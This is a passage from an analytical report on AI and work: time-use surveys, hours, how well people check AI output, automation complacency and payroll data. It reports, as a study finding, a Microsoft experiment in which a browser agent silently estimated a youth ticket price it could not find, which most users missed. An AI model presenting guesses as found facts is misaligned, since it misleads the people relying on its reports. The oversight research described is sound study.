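None of these studies reports that people worked shorter weeks, although most didn't measure hours. Accountants who used AI logged more billable hours. Taobao pays its support workers mainly by the number of chats they complete, which rewards speed, although it also pays a quality bonus that discourages rushing. Radiologists mostly don't choose how many scans they read, because other doctors order them. Workers thus tend to spend saved time on more cases when somebody profits from the extra cases and can supply them, much as at the software company whose managers asked for more pull requests. Some employers intend to reduce staff instead. In a survey by Gartner (2026), 31% of customer-service leaders had made or were planning AI-driven layoffs of frontline staff.

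If the remaining work needs more judgement, Autor asks whether juniors can acquire it once AI does the routine work that used to teach them. The evidence is mixed. When the assistant studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues went offline, staff who had used it still solved more problems than before they got it, and those who had followed its suggestions closely kept the largest gains. But the Polish doctors apparently found fewer polyps without AI than before they had it. One possible reason for the difference is that support staff read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, while a doctor can wait for the software to mark something.

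## Surveys of time use and working hours

Company systems record when someone merges a code change or closes a chat, but they miss the hour someone spends looking for a file or thinking about a client. Surveys can cover the whole day, and they can reach workers at firms that never share their records. But they rely on workers to remember how they spent their time and to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI.

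### What frequent users notice

On 16 November 2026, the polling firm Gallup published its latest findings on how American employees spend their time. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), frequent AI users say they spend less time searching and writing than before they used AI at work. Most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

In the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial, regular users spent less time on email but no less time in meetings, which depend on colleagues.

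The answers about mental effort are harder to reconcile with the hopeful account. If AI removed routine work and people spent the time saved on the demanding tasks they kept, many should find their days more tiring. Perhaps AI also made the demanding tasks easier, or saved too little time for people to notice a difference.

Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees between 4 and 19 February 2026, and only 28% of them used AI at least a few times a week, according to Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. Among employees whose organisations had adopted AI, 65% thought it had improved their productivity, but only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. The 65% includes people who noticed a slight improvement, so a fairer comparison with the one in ten is the 16% who called the effect on their productivity extremely positive.

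### Engineers who write less code

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, put similar questions to professional software engineers who used AI coding assistants. In October 2024, 158 engineers responded, and in April 2025, 101 did, with 95 responding both times. The researchers asked whether engineers felt they spent "more or less time" on each of six tasks when using an AI assistant. In April 2025, 82% reported spending less time writing code and 2% reported spending more.

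The table gives the average answers of the 88 engineers who rated every task both times. A score of 1 means much less time, 3 about the same and 5 much more.

| Task | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Refactoring (reorganising existing code) | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| Debugging | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Designing | 2.94 | 2.89 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |

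Reviewing was the only task with an average above 3 in April 2025, and its rise since October could be due to chance. When Vella and Blincoe compared the tasks that create code (designing, writing and refactoring) with those that verify it (reviewing, testing and debugging), the balance had moved towards verification by more than chance would explain. But the average for the three verification tasks was 2.92, so the engineers didn't report spending more time on verification overall. The balance moved because they reported a larger drop in time spent creating code.

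Of the respondents, 69% reported spending less time on the six tasks taken together. Vella and Blincoe suggest that much of the freed time went into what they call *supervisory engineering work*, which means directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it. The questionnaire had no category for this, so an engineer who spent an hour directing an assistant could have counted it as writing, as reviewing or as neither. The small rise in reviewing therefore probably understates how much checking people did.

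In both rounds, 84% said that AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had worsened their mental effort, their concentration or the feedback they get while working rose from 14% to 27%. One engineer was "in the zone" less often because they kept switching context while the AI produced code. The Microsoft developer who fitted meetings and reviews into the time spent waiting for an agent described a similar working day.

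The survey probably makes AI look better than it was for engineers in general. Vella and Blincoe recruited most participants through professional networks, 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, and people who had stopped using AI could not take part. GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT were the most common tools at the time, so the answers describe help with writing code more than agents that take over whole tasks.

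The question is also ambiguous. Suppose an engineer now writes each feature in half the time but builds twice as many. That engineer spends as long writing code each week as before, and could truthfully answer either "less" or "about the same".

### New tasks in Danish workplaces

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with Denmark's statistics office on a much larger survey and could link the answers to payroll records. About 25,000 people responded in November and December 2024, from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that employers made a large difference. Where the employer did not encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where the employer did all three, the shares were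 93% and 28%.

In those most supportive workplaces, 19% reported saving more than an hour a day, but the question covered only "the days when you used AI chatbots". Someone who saves 75 minutes on the one day a week they use a chatbot saves about 3% of a 40-hour week. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average saving among users at 3%, or a little over an hour a week.

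Some of that hour went into work that hadn't existed before. About 8% of chatbot users in workplaces without any employer initiative had taken on entirely new tasks because of AI, and about 17% in workplaces with one. Humlum and Vestergaard sorted people's descriptions of these tasks into types:

- Roughly two fifths of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy and refining the result.
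- About a third involved checking AI's output for quality or compliance with rules.
- About a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a policy on how colleagues may use it.

AI also created work for people who didn't use it. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of it. The bank employee who has to deal with customers' AI assistants is in a similar position.

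The remaining human work therefore includes new tasks as well as old ones that AI can't do. Some of the new work is checking AI output, which respondents reported as a new duty. Some may also be temporary, such as writing a firm's AI policy. The survey shows how many people had new tasks but not how many hours those tasks took, so it can't show whether they used up the 3%.

### A few workers save most of the hours

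*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026), by two Bank of Korea economists, analyses answers from 5,512 Korean workers surveyed online in May and June 2025. Respondents reported how AI had changed their weekly hours on each of their main tasks, which is easier than estimating the change for the whole week. People who had used AI for work in the previous week saved an average of 3.8% of their working time, and the average across all workers was 1.4%. About half of users saved almost nothing, while some saved more than 20%.

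A single task accounted for about 70% of the typical user's time savings. People saved the most time on tasks such as data analysis, problem-solving and preparing teaching materials, while a few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer with AI. The savings thus came from a small part of the working week, and most of each job did not change.

*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found a still more uneven pattern in the United States, in a survey of 20,275 workers between 21 June and 11 August 2026. A third used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. Only 9% said it saved them eight hours or more, but that group accounted for over half of all hours saved. In information and technology, 74% of workers reported saving at least an hour, against 20% in hospitality and other services.

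The people who save the most time have jobs closest to Amodei's description, but most of them are still far from it. Someone who saves eight hours of a 40-hour week works 1.25 times as fast, while a tenfold gain would mean saving 36 hours. The figures also depend on a small number of large answers. If a few people rounded five hours up to eight, the total would change much more than it would from similar rounding by the many people who save one hour. Lazer and colleagues recruited respondents from online panels, not at random, and weighted the answers to match the population. The weighting corrects for age and education but not for a greater interest in technology among people who answer online surveys.

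### Leisure, output or longer days

In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they would spend saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they would do more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they would use it for breaks or leisure. These answers are intentions, because the question was worded "If AI chatbots save time on a task, do you expect to", though Humlum and Vestergaard describe them as what workers did. People may also hesitate to tell a researcher that they would use the time for breaks or leisure.

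Suh and Oh came to nearly the opposite conclusion, that Korean workers took most of the gain as *on-the-job leisure*, meaning time at work when they aren't working. The researchers also asked each worker how much they now produced if their output before AI counted as 100. The hours people had saved were almost unrelated to the change in their output, with a correlation of 0.008, where 1 would be a perfect match. Many salaried employees have a fixed amount to get done, and someone who finishes early has little reason to ask for more.

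Their figures support only part of that conclusion. The idle share of users' time at work rose by 1.3 percentage points. If people actively work for at least 80% of their time at work, a 3.8% saving equals at least 3 percentage points of that time, so less than half of the saved time became idle time. The near-zero correlation is also weak evidence, because rough guesses about hours and output would hide a real link between them. More than a third of users said their output had fallen since they began using AI, which suggests that some were still learning and that others may have misread the question.

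Other evidence points to longer workdays. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which interviewers take people through their previous day in 15-minute steps. Such diaries should be more accurate than guesses about a typical week, and they include work done at home. The researchers measured each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents. They pooled diaries from more than 124,000 people outside the technology sector from 2004 to 2023. Each person contributed only one day, so the study compared different people over the years instead of following the same ones.

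After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, working hours in occupations highly exposed to AI rose relative to those in less exposed ones. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 more hours of work a week. People in the more exposed occupations spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

That is a surprisingly large effect for a year in which few people used AI heavily. According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 9% of American employees without management duties and 17% of leaders used AI frequently in 2023. Suppose the share of workers using AI was 25 percentage points higher in the exposed occupations than in the others. If AI use alone explained the gap, each of those additional users would have had to work 15 extra hours a week. Something else, such as a change in remote work, probably affected the same occupations at the same time.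 Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't and found no change in recorded hours.

Jiang and colleagues also found that when much office work moved into people's homes in 2020, hours rose more in jobs that were more exposed to AI monitoring. Some of the longer days may therefore come from software that watches people work rather than software that does their work.

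Employers' expectations could explain why saved time becomes leisure in one place and more work in another. Among American workers who said that almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more work since AI became available. Where only a few people used it, 25% said so. A manager may overlook an hour that one person saves, but is likely to notice and raise the target when the whole office saves an hour. Jiang and colleagues likewise found the largest increases in hours where workers had little bargaining power. If AI took over 90% of a job, the worker could hardly hide the 36 free hours a week in longer breaks, so the Korean pattern probably wouldn't survive automation on that scale.

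People may also raise their own workload. For their 2026 article *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. Employees who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without anyone asking them to. One company is too few to support a general claim, but surveys of employers' demands would miss this kind of voluntary work.

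### Unpaid time on enjoyable tasks

Workers sometimes spend extra time on a task because they like it. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, includes this in a model of an O-ring job. The employer can offer an hourly contract that sets the hours for every task, or one that sets a minimum for each task and lets the worker add more.

Suppose a designer works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them sketching, which the designer loves. Under a bundle contract at $50 an hour, the employer pays $2,000. Under a contract with minimum hours, the employer could pay for only two hours of sketching, because the designer will happily add the other eight. In Gans's model, the employer doesn't save the $400 for those eight hours, because total pay is the same whenever both contracts lead to the same division of time. The employer still pays $2,000, now for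 32 paid hours at $62.50 each, presumably because the designer judges the job as a whole and wouldn't accept less for the same week.

The contracts do differ when the designer wants to sketch for longer than the employer wants. A minimum can make someone spend more time on a task, but it can't stop them from spending 20 hours on it when 10 would be best for the job. Gans calls the result a containment motive for automation. The employer may give the enjoyable task to AI to keep the worker from spending time on it, apart from any saving on pay. A salaried contract that sets the price of the whole bundle in detail removes the problem.

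The model makes a full working day harder to interpret when it is applied to the last 10% of a job. If the remaining tasks are the ones people enjoy, they may well grow to fill the week even if the extra hours add little that a customer would pay for. Payroll records wouldn't show this, because two jobs with the same paid hours can differ in how long people work and on what. The Danish finding of unchanged recorded hours is therefore consistent with some extra unpaid work.

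But employers could also automate the pleasant tasks first and leave people with the dull ones. Suh and Oh asked Korean workers which of their tasks gave them a sense of achievement. With AI, the share of time they spent on these tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

### How self-reports mislead

People who say that AI saved them an hour are estimating how long the work would have taken without it. Developers in METR's study felt faster with AI but worked more slowly, so these estimates can be badly wrong. People notice an email that took one minute instead of ten more easily than the scattered minutes they spent rewording instructions.

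Survey results also depend on who responds. Gallup found in May 2026 that 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes thought it made them more productive, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Using AI for more purposes may bring larger gains, but people who gain more also have more reason to find new uses, and people who are disappointed tend to stop using it.

A survey of current AI users overstates the average time saved if people who save no time are more likely to stop using it. Suppose 100 people try AI, and it saves 40 of them two hours a week and the rest nothing. If 40 of those who save nothing quit, the 60 remaining users save an average of 1.3 hours a week, compared with 0.8 for everyone who tried it.

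Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that employees who use AI describe gains in speed and creativity, but that they were more likely to hold good jobs before they used it. Some of the gains they credit to AI may come from having interesting work and a helpful manager.

Answers also vary with rank. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2 December 2026) reported that most ordinary workers disagreed with their bosses on that point. Both groups may be right about their own days, since bosses use AI more often. A firm that asks only its managers would get much more favourable answers than its staff would give.

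### The "botsitting" figures

Surveys by companies that sell AI products have all these problems, and the companies also have a commercial interest in the results. The term "botsitting", for the time people spend managing AI tools, comes from Glean's *Work AI Index*, and one figure in circulation is 6.4 hours a week. The report stresses that 53% of workers can't reach critical information through their AI systems, and that workers at "context-rich" organisations spend 9% less of their AI time on botsitting. These findings point to a remedy close to Glean's own product, which is software that lets AI search a company's own information.

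Well-run companies probably give their AI better access to information and train their staff better, so the comparison can't show that access causes the difference. Even if access did cause it, a 9% cut from 6.4 hours is only about half an hour a week. People also decide for themselves what counts as managing AI, so one person might call writing a careful instruction botsitting while another considers it the most valuable part of the job.

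Most importantly, the figure leaves out how much work the AI did. If AI did work that would have taken 36 hours by hand, spending 6.4 hours managing it would save 29.6 hours. With the four hours of tasks left to the worker, the old week's work would take 10.4 hours, and the worker would be 3.8 times as fast. If AI did work that would have taken only five hours by hand, the same 6.4 hours would make the worker slower than before.

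## How well people check AI's work

A worker can always spend less time managing AI by reading its output less carefully, and a timesheet won't show how carefully they read. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of two analysts who each ask AI for a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes 90 minutes by hand. One compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, the first analyst has become 2.6 times as fast and the second 15 times as fast, but the second analyst's brief still contains two errors that somebody else will have to find.

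The speed-up formula also doesn't distinguish between work that has become easier to check and reviewers who have stopped looking closely. If AI automates 90% of a job and reviewers cut checking from 30% to 10% of the time the automated work would take by hand, the speed-up rises from 2.7 to 5.3 in either case.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that engineers who consider human operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These are the tasks the engineers couldn't work out how to automate, so they tend to be the hardest. The operator also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

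Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Experiments from around 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge whether those decisions are right.

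Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. But manual skills fade without practice, and people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Operators also need to know what the process is doing when they step in. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, which someone who has to take over suddenly can't do. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. The most successful automated systems might therefore need the most spending on training.

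Most office work is more forgiving than running a chemical plant. A lawyer reviewing a contract can take another hour or ask a colleague, and the half-hour limit may not apply to reading varied documents. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on speed. The Alibaba support workers who took over chats after an AI agent had upset the customer were in much the same position as her operators.

### Why checking differs from making

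People who write a report usually know when it is good enough, but people who check one have no obvious point at which to stop, because they don't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains this in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article republished by the Kansas Press Association. Reviewers who find an error have to go through another round of correcting and checking, while those who find none have nothing to show for their time. She compares the work to airport security screening, where inspectors miss unusual threats more often than common ones because they come to expect that nothing is there.

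AI drafts are also hard to check because the good and bad parts sound equally confident, and people tend to believe text that is easy to read. According to an analysis of 86 studies that Feigh cites, people remember what they produced far better than what they only read. Reviewers who have never worked through the filings may not know enough about the companies to notice an odd figure.

### When to stop, and what a lapse costs

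Lijo models checking with a rule from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. Let *v* be the minutes a reviewer spends on one output, and *k* the average time it takes to find an error if there is one. Then

share of errors caught = 1 − e^(−*v*/*k*)

If *k* is five minutes, catching 80% of errors takes eight minutes per output, and catching 20% takes just over one.

How long a reviewer should keep reading depends on how much time a missed error would take to fix later. Suppose an error takes 10 minutes to repair before the client receives the work and 600 minutes afterward, so catching it saves 590 minutes. Suppose also that finding an error takes five more minutes of reading on average, however long the reviewer has already read. Another minute of reading is then worthwhile as long as more than 5/590, or 0.85%, of outputs still contain an undetected error. If 5% of the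 AI's outputs contain an error, the reviewer should spend about nine minutes on each, and if 2% do, about four. Either way, 0.85% of outputs go out with an error. In this model, better AI saves reviewers time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%, when checking is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose a reviewer gets 100 outputs, five of them bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad outputs misses one, but if attention drops and the reviewer catches only 20%, four get through. The table adds the review time, calculated with Lijo's rule, and shows what happens when the volume grows tenfold.

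| Situation | Bad outputs | Hours of checking | Share caught | Bad outputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs, careful reviewer | 5 | 13 | 80% | 1 |
| 100 outputs, attention drops | 5 | 2 | 20% | 4 |
| 1,000 outputs, same care | 50 | 134 | 80% | 10 |
| 1,000 outputs, attention drops | 50 | 19 | 20% | 40 |
| 1,000 outputs, no extra hours | 50 | 13 | 15% | 43 |

When volume rises tenfold, even a careful reviewer passes ten times as many bad outputs and needs more than three working weeks to check everything. If the firm adds no hours, each output gets under a minute of review, and 43 bad ones get through even if reviewers work as hard as before. The software company that told its engineers to double their pull requests was somewhere between these cases, since reviewers commented on about as many changes as before while the total number of changes tripled.

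Reviewers also have trouble noticing when their own attention drops. The careful reviewer finds four errors in 100 outputs, while the inattentive one finds one and so has reason to think the AI is right 99% of the time. Under Lijo's rule, someone who believes that should spend about 50 seconds on each output, which would catch only about 15% of the errors. The next batch would look even cleaner, and the reviewer would soon stop checking altogether. Only a separate audit or a client's complaint would reveal the problem.

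More accurate AI only partly solves this. If the error rate fell tenfold as the volume rose tenfold, the 1,000 outputs would again contain five errors, but these would be harder to catch because people are worse at finding rare errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research by Bastani and Cachon showing that it costs more to keep supervisors vigilant as AI gets more accurate. If volume grows faster than accuracy, total harm also grows. For example, if a review agency gets three times as many applications and halves its error rate, it makes 50% more harmful approvals.

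### How many errors people find

Two studies found catch rates well below the 80% in the example. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and co-authors in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. In a similar test reported in *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos and disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely acted on their disagreement, revising their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and 17% of the cases without one. At these catch rates, three or four of the five bad outputs in the example would get through.

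AI agents make checking harder because the reviewer may have to trace a result through a long series of steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research experiments on how well people do this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and records its steps with screenshots.

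In the first experiment, participants ran tasks with the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

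The second experiment compared three ways of summarising the agent's record. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The checklist also took longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer. Each format was used on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. The flowchart drew attention to the agent's plan, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a number on the page.

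For the third experiment, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the standard record. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Participants were right in 37 of 48 judgements (77%) with the new interface and 35 of 48 (73%) with the standard record. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each, so the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting correct answers. When they spotted an error, they took 230 seconds with the new interface instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 7 instead of 3.6.

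These studies were small and their agents are now outdated, but the conditions favoured checking. Participants knew they were meant to look for errors, half the answers in the last experiment were wrong, and they could use the browser to redo the task. Several said they would make less effort in everyday work, especially when little was at stake. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

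### Trusting an AI that is usually right

Many people sometimes use AI's work without checking it. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) cites a global study in which 66% of employees who use AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, in which about 75% of those who answered the question said they check AI's output at least some of the time. These findings can both be true, because people who check only some of the time also use output they haven't checked.

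Skipping the check is sensible when the AI is reliable enough and an error would do little harm. It becomes *over-reliance* when people accept wrong output that they could have caught. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants who saw an AI's top two answers were only somewhat able to tell when its suggestion was wrong. They adopted it 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. The AI had low confidence on these 122 questions and got 76 of them wrong. Even people who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 29% of the time, compared with 22% for those who adopted it. Over-reliance therefore did little to lower accuracy here, because most people couldn't have answered the question anyway. This is a problem for professionals, because it means that people are least able to check AI on the tasks where they most need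 its help.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found much less over-reliance in teams that answered questions with AI advice. When a team was right at first, wrong advice misled it only 1.7% of the time, and teams missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from correct advice. They may have done so well because they had an initial answer of their own to compare with the AI's. But when AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one more than 10% of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take correct advice 64.5% of the time.

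Laboratory results may exaggerate over-reliance at work, because participants lose little if they miss an error. Lijo makes this point about the consultants who did worse with GPT-4 on a task beyond its ability. They may have trusted the model too much, or they may have judged correctly that careful checking wasn't worth the trouble in an experiment. Telling some participants how often the model errs, or raising the stakes for some, would separate the two explanations. Lijo tested the effect of stated error rates on an AI reviewer. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The result isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows that a mistaken belief alone can make a reviewer faster and worse.

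### Supervising several agents at once

An agent that works for 15 minutes leaves its user free to start another, so people increasingly supervise several at once. They have to remember what each one is doing, without the knowledge of the current state that Bainbridge's operators gained by coming in early. Participants in the first Microsoft experiment wanted to do other things while the agent ran, but some found it hard to follow its record again when they returned.

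*ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a tool designed to help programmers keep track of several AI agents at once. The researchers interviewed 14 people and then ran a controlled study with 16 participants. With the tool, participants completed more tickets, ran more agents at once and spent less effort keeping track of them. But they didn't feel more in control, and some felt less familiar with the code because the tool did the tracking for them. If they had been learning the code by tracking the agents, the tool may have made them faster at supervising but worse at reviewing, though the study didn't settle this.

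When an agent keeps asking users to approve its next step, they can also stop paying attention to what they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as "approval fatigue". Experienced developers take other shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

The main figures on fatigue come from a survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large American companies by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) at Boston Consulting Group. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* defines the term as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users had experienced it, and people who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. UNLEASH (2026) reports that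 those affected had 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors than other workers. Fortune (2026) reports that workers said they were more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more.

The survey can't show that supervising AI caused the errors. Heavy workloads may lead people to use more tools, make more mistakes and feel more tired. The number of tools is also only a rough measure of the number of agents, because one person can run ten agents in a single program. Still, the 14% figure suggests that most people who used AI in early 2026 were not exhausted.

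### Whether the skill to check fades

Checking depends on expertise that people mostly gained by doing the work themselves. Bainbridge's argument implies that if they stop doing the work, they will get worse at checking it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* and consider the question open.

The best-known field evidence is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors found fewer precancerous polyps when working without AI after their centres had introduced it than they had before. Margondai and colleagues also criticise the study because only 19 doctors took part and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent looking for polyps. They add that other measures, such as the number of polyps found per examination, didn't fall significantly, which is odd if the doctors had lost skill.

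Aviation offers firmer evidence. A 2014 study found that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their ability to fly by hand but get worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what has failed and deciding what to do next. A reviewer needs similar skills, so a lawyer who has delegated drafting to AI might still write a decent clause but be slower to notice that one is missing.

Studies of AI in writing and office work are weaker. In an experiment with 54 people, 83% of those who wrote an essay with a language model couldn't accurately quote from it just afterwards, though other researchers have since criticised the study's analysis. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers, people who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically when they used it. That may be because tasks that AI does well need less thought, which wouldn't mean that people had lost any ability.

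Research on calculators gives some reason for optimism. Two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving. But a student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while an AI agent can take over that decision. Someone who reviews finished work all day gets much less practice than a student who sets up the problem.

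Even if experts keep their skills, a firm can lose those skills when the experts leave. Tate and Yang (2026) warn in *'Like drinking from a firehose'* that if expert reviewers resign, junior colleagues who trust AI more may replace them and approve its work quickly. Fewer openings for juniors would make the experts harder to replace.

### Remedies, and how well they work

A firm can have another AI check the work before a person sees it, a remedy researchers have tested more directly than most. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. He didn't measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured them for a different checker, and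 people confirmed 83% of the mistakes it flagged, although the checker found only 60% of planted ones.

The benefit of an automated check depends on how carefully a person reviews the output afterward. Suppose the check catches 71% of the 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, leaving 14 or 15. A person who then catches 80% of those misses about three. But if the person relaxes because of the automated check and catches only 20%, about 12 errors remain, slightly more than the ten that a careful person would miss without the check. People who use such aids tend to miss the problems that the aid didn't flag, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls an error of omission.

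In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 open-source projects. Reviews that involved AI agents often reached a decision faster, but review quality didn't improve. The researchers judged quality by warning signs, such as very large changes or heavy reliance on the same reviewer, rather than by counting bugs. Projects also used AI reviewers more for large changes, so the comparison may be unfair to the AI reviewers.

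Reviewers can also focus on the outputs most likely to contain errors. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 outputs are risky and contain 40 of the 50 errors. Spreading 13 hours of review evenly over all 1,000 outputs lets 43 errors through, while spending them all on the risky 200 lets 28 through. This works only if the firm knows which outputs are risky, so it should also check a random sample of the rest. Lijo calculates that a firm must audit 352 outputs in a row without finding an error before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%.

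The evidence for sampling by risk comes from a simulation. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) modelled a system in which AI flags suspicious cases in SNAP, the US food-aid programme, for people to review. If AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review helped because it caught errors in cases that AI hadn't flagged. The success rates for AI and human reviewers were assumptions, and no agency has tested the result in practice.

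Several experiments have tested whether clearer evidence from the AI helps people check its work. In fact-checking experiments described in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), showing people only the evidence the AI had found raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was correct. When its verdict was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% they achieved without help. Other forms of help increased over-reliance and gave no overall gain. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that source passages and AI explanations both made checking faster, but that explanations which recommended a decision led people to miss errors. This fits the earlier finding that law students worked faster when AI highlighted passages in a complaint but not when it summarised them. An agent should therefore show where each figure came from and leave the verdict to the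 reviewer. It could also list what it looked for and didn't find, as several Microsoft participants asked, to help reviewers notice omissions.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. This takes little time for a yes-or-no decision, but for a 40-page report it means writing the report without AI, which defeats the purpose of using it. Firms could therefore use this method only for small decisions or for a sample of larger ones.

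Practice without AI is the least tested remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. Mitchell and colleagues propose that firms protect reviewers' skills and rotate them between duties, but their paper doesn't test the idea. Practice would also reduce the time AI saves. In a job where AI has taken over 36 of 40 hours and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work by hand, doing one in ten of the automated tasks by hand would lower the speed-up from 5.3 to 3.7 times, and doing one in fifty would lower it to 4.8. A firm could make further use of the practice by having AI do the same tasks separately and comparing the results, which would show how often the AI gets them wrong.

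## Employment and hiring data

Checking AI's work takes experienced people, and most professions get them by hiring beginners and training them. Employment records can show whether firms still hire and train beginners, and whether the occupations that AI partly automates are growing or shrinking. The records don't show how people spend their time at work, but they cover millions of workers, and a firm that needs fewer people will eventually have fewer on its payroll.

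### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked a fixed set of its client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed to AI, using the exposure scores of Eloundou and her co-authors.

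The study found no widespread displacement among workers of all ages combined. Employment in the sample rose about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026. It rose about 4% in the group most exposed to AI.

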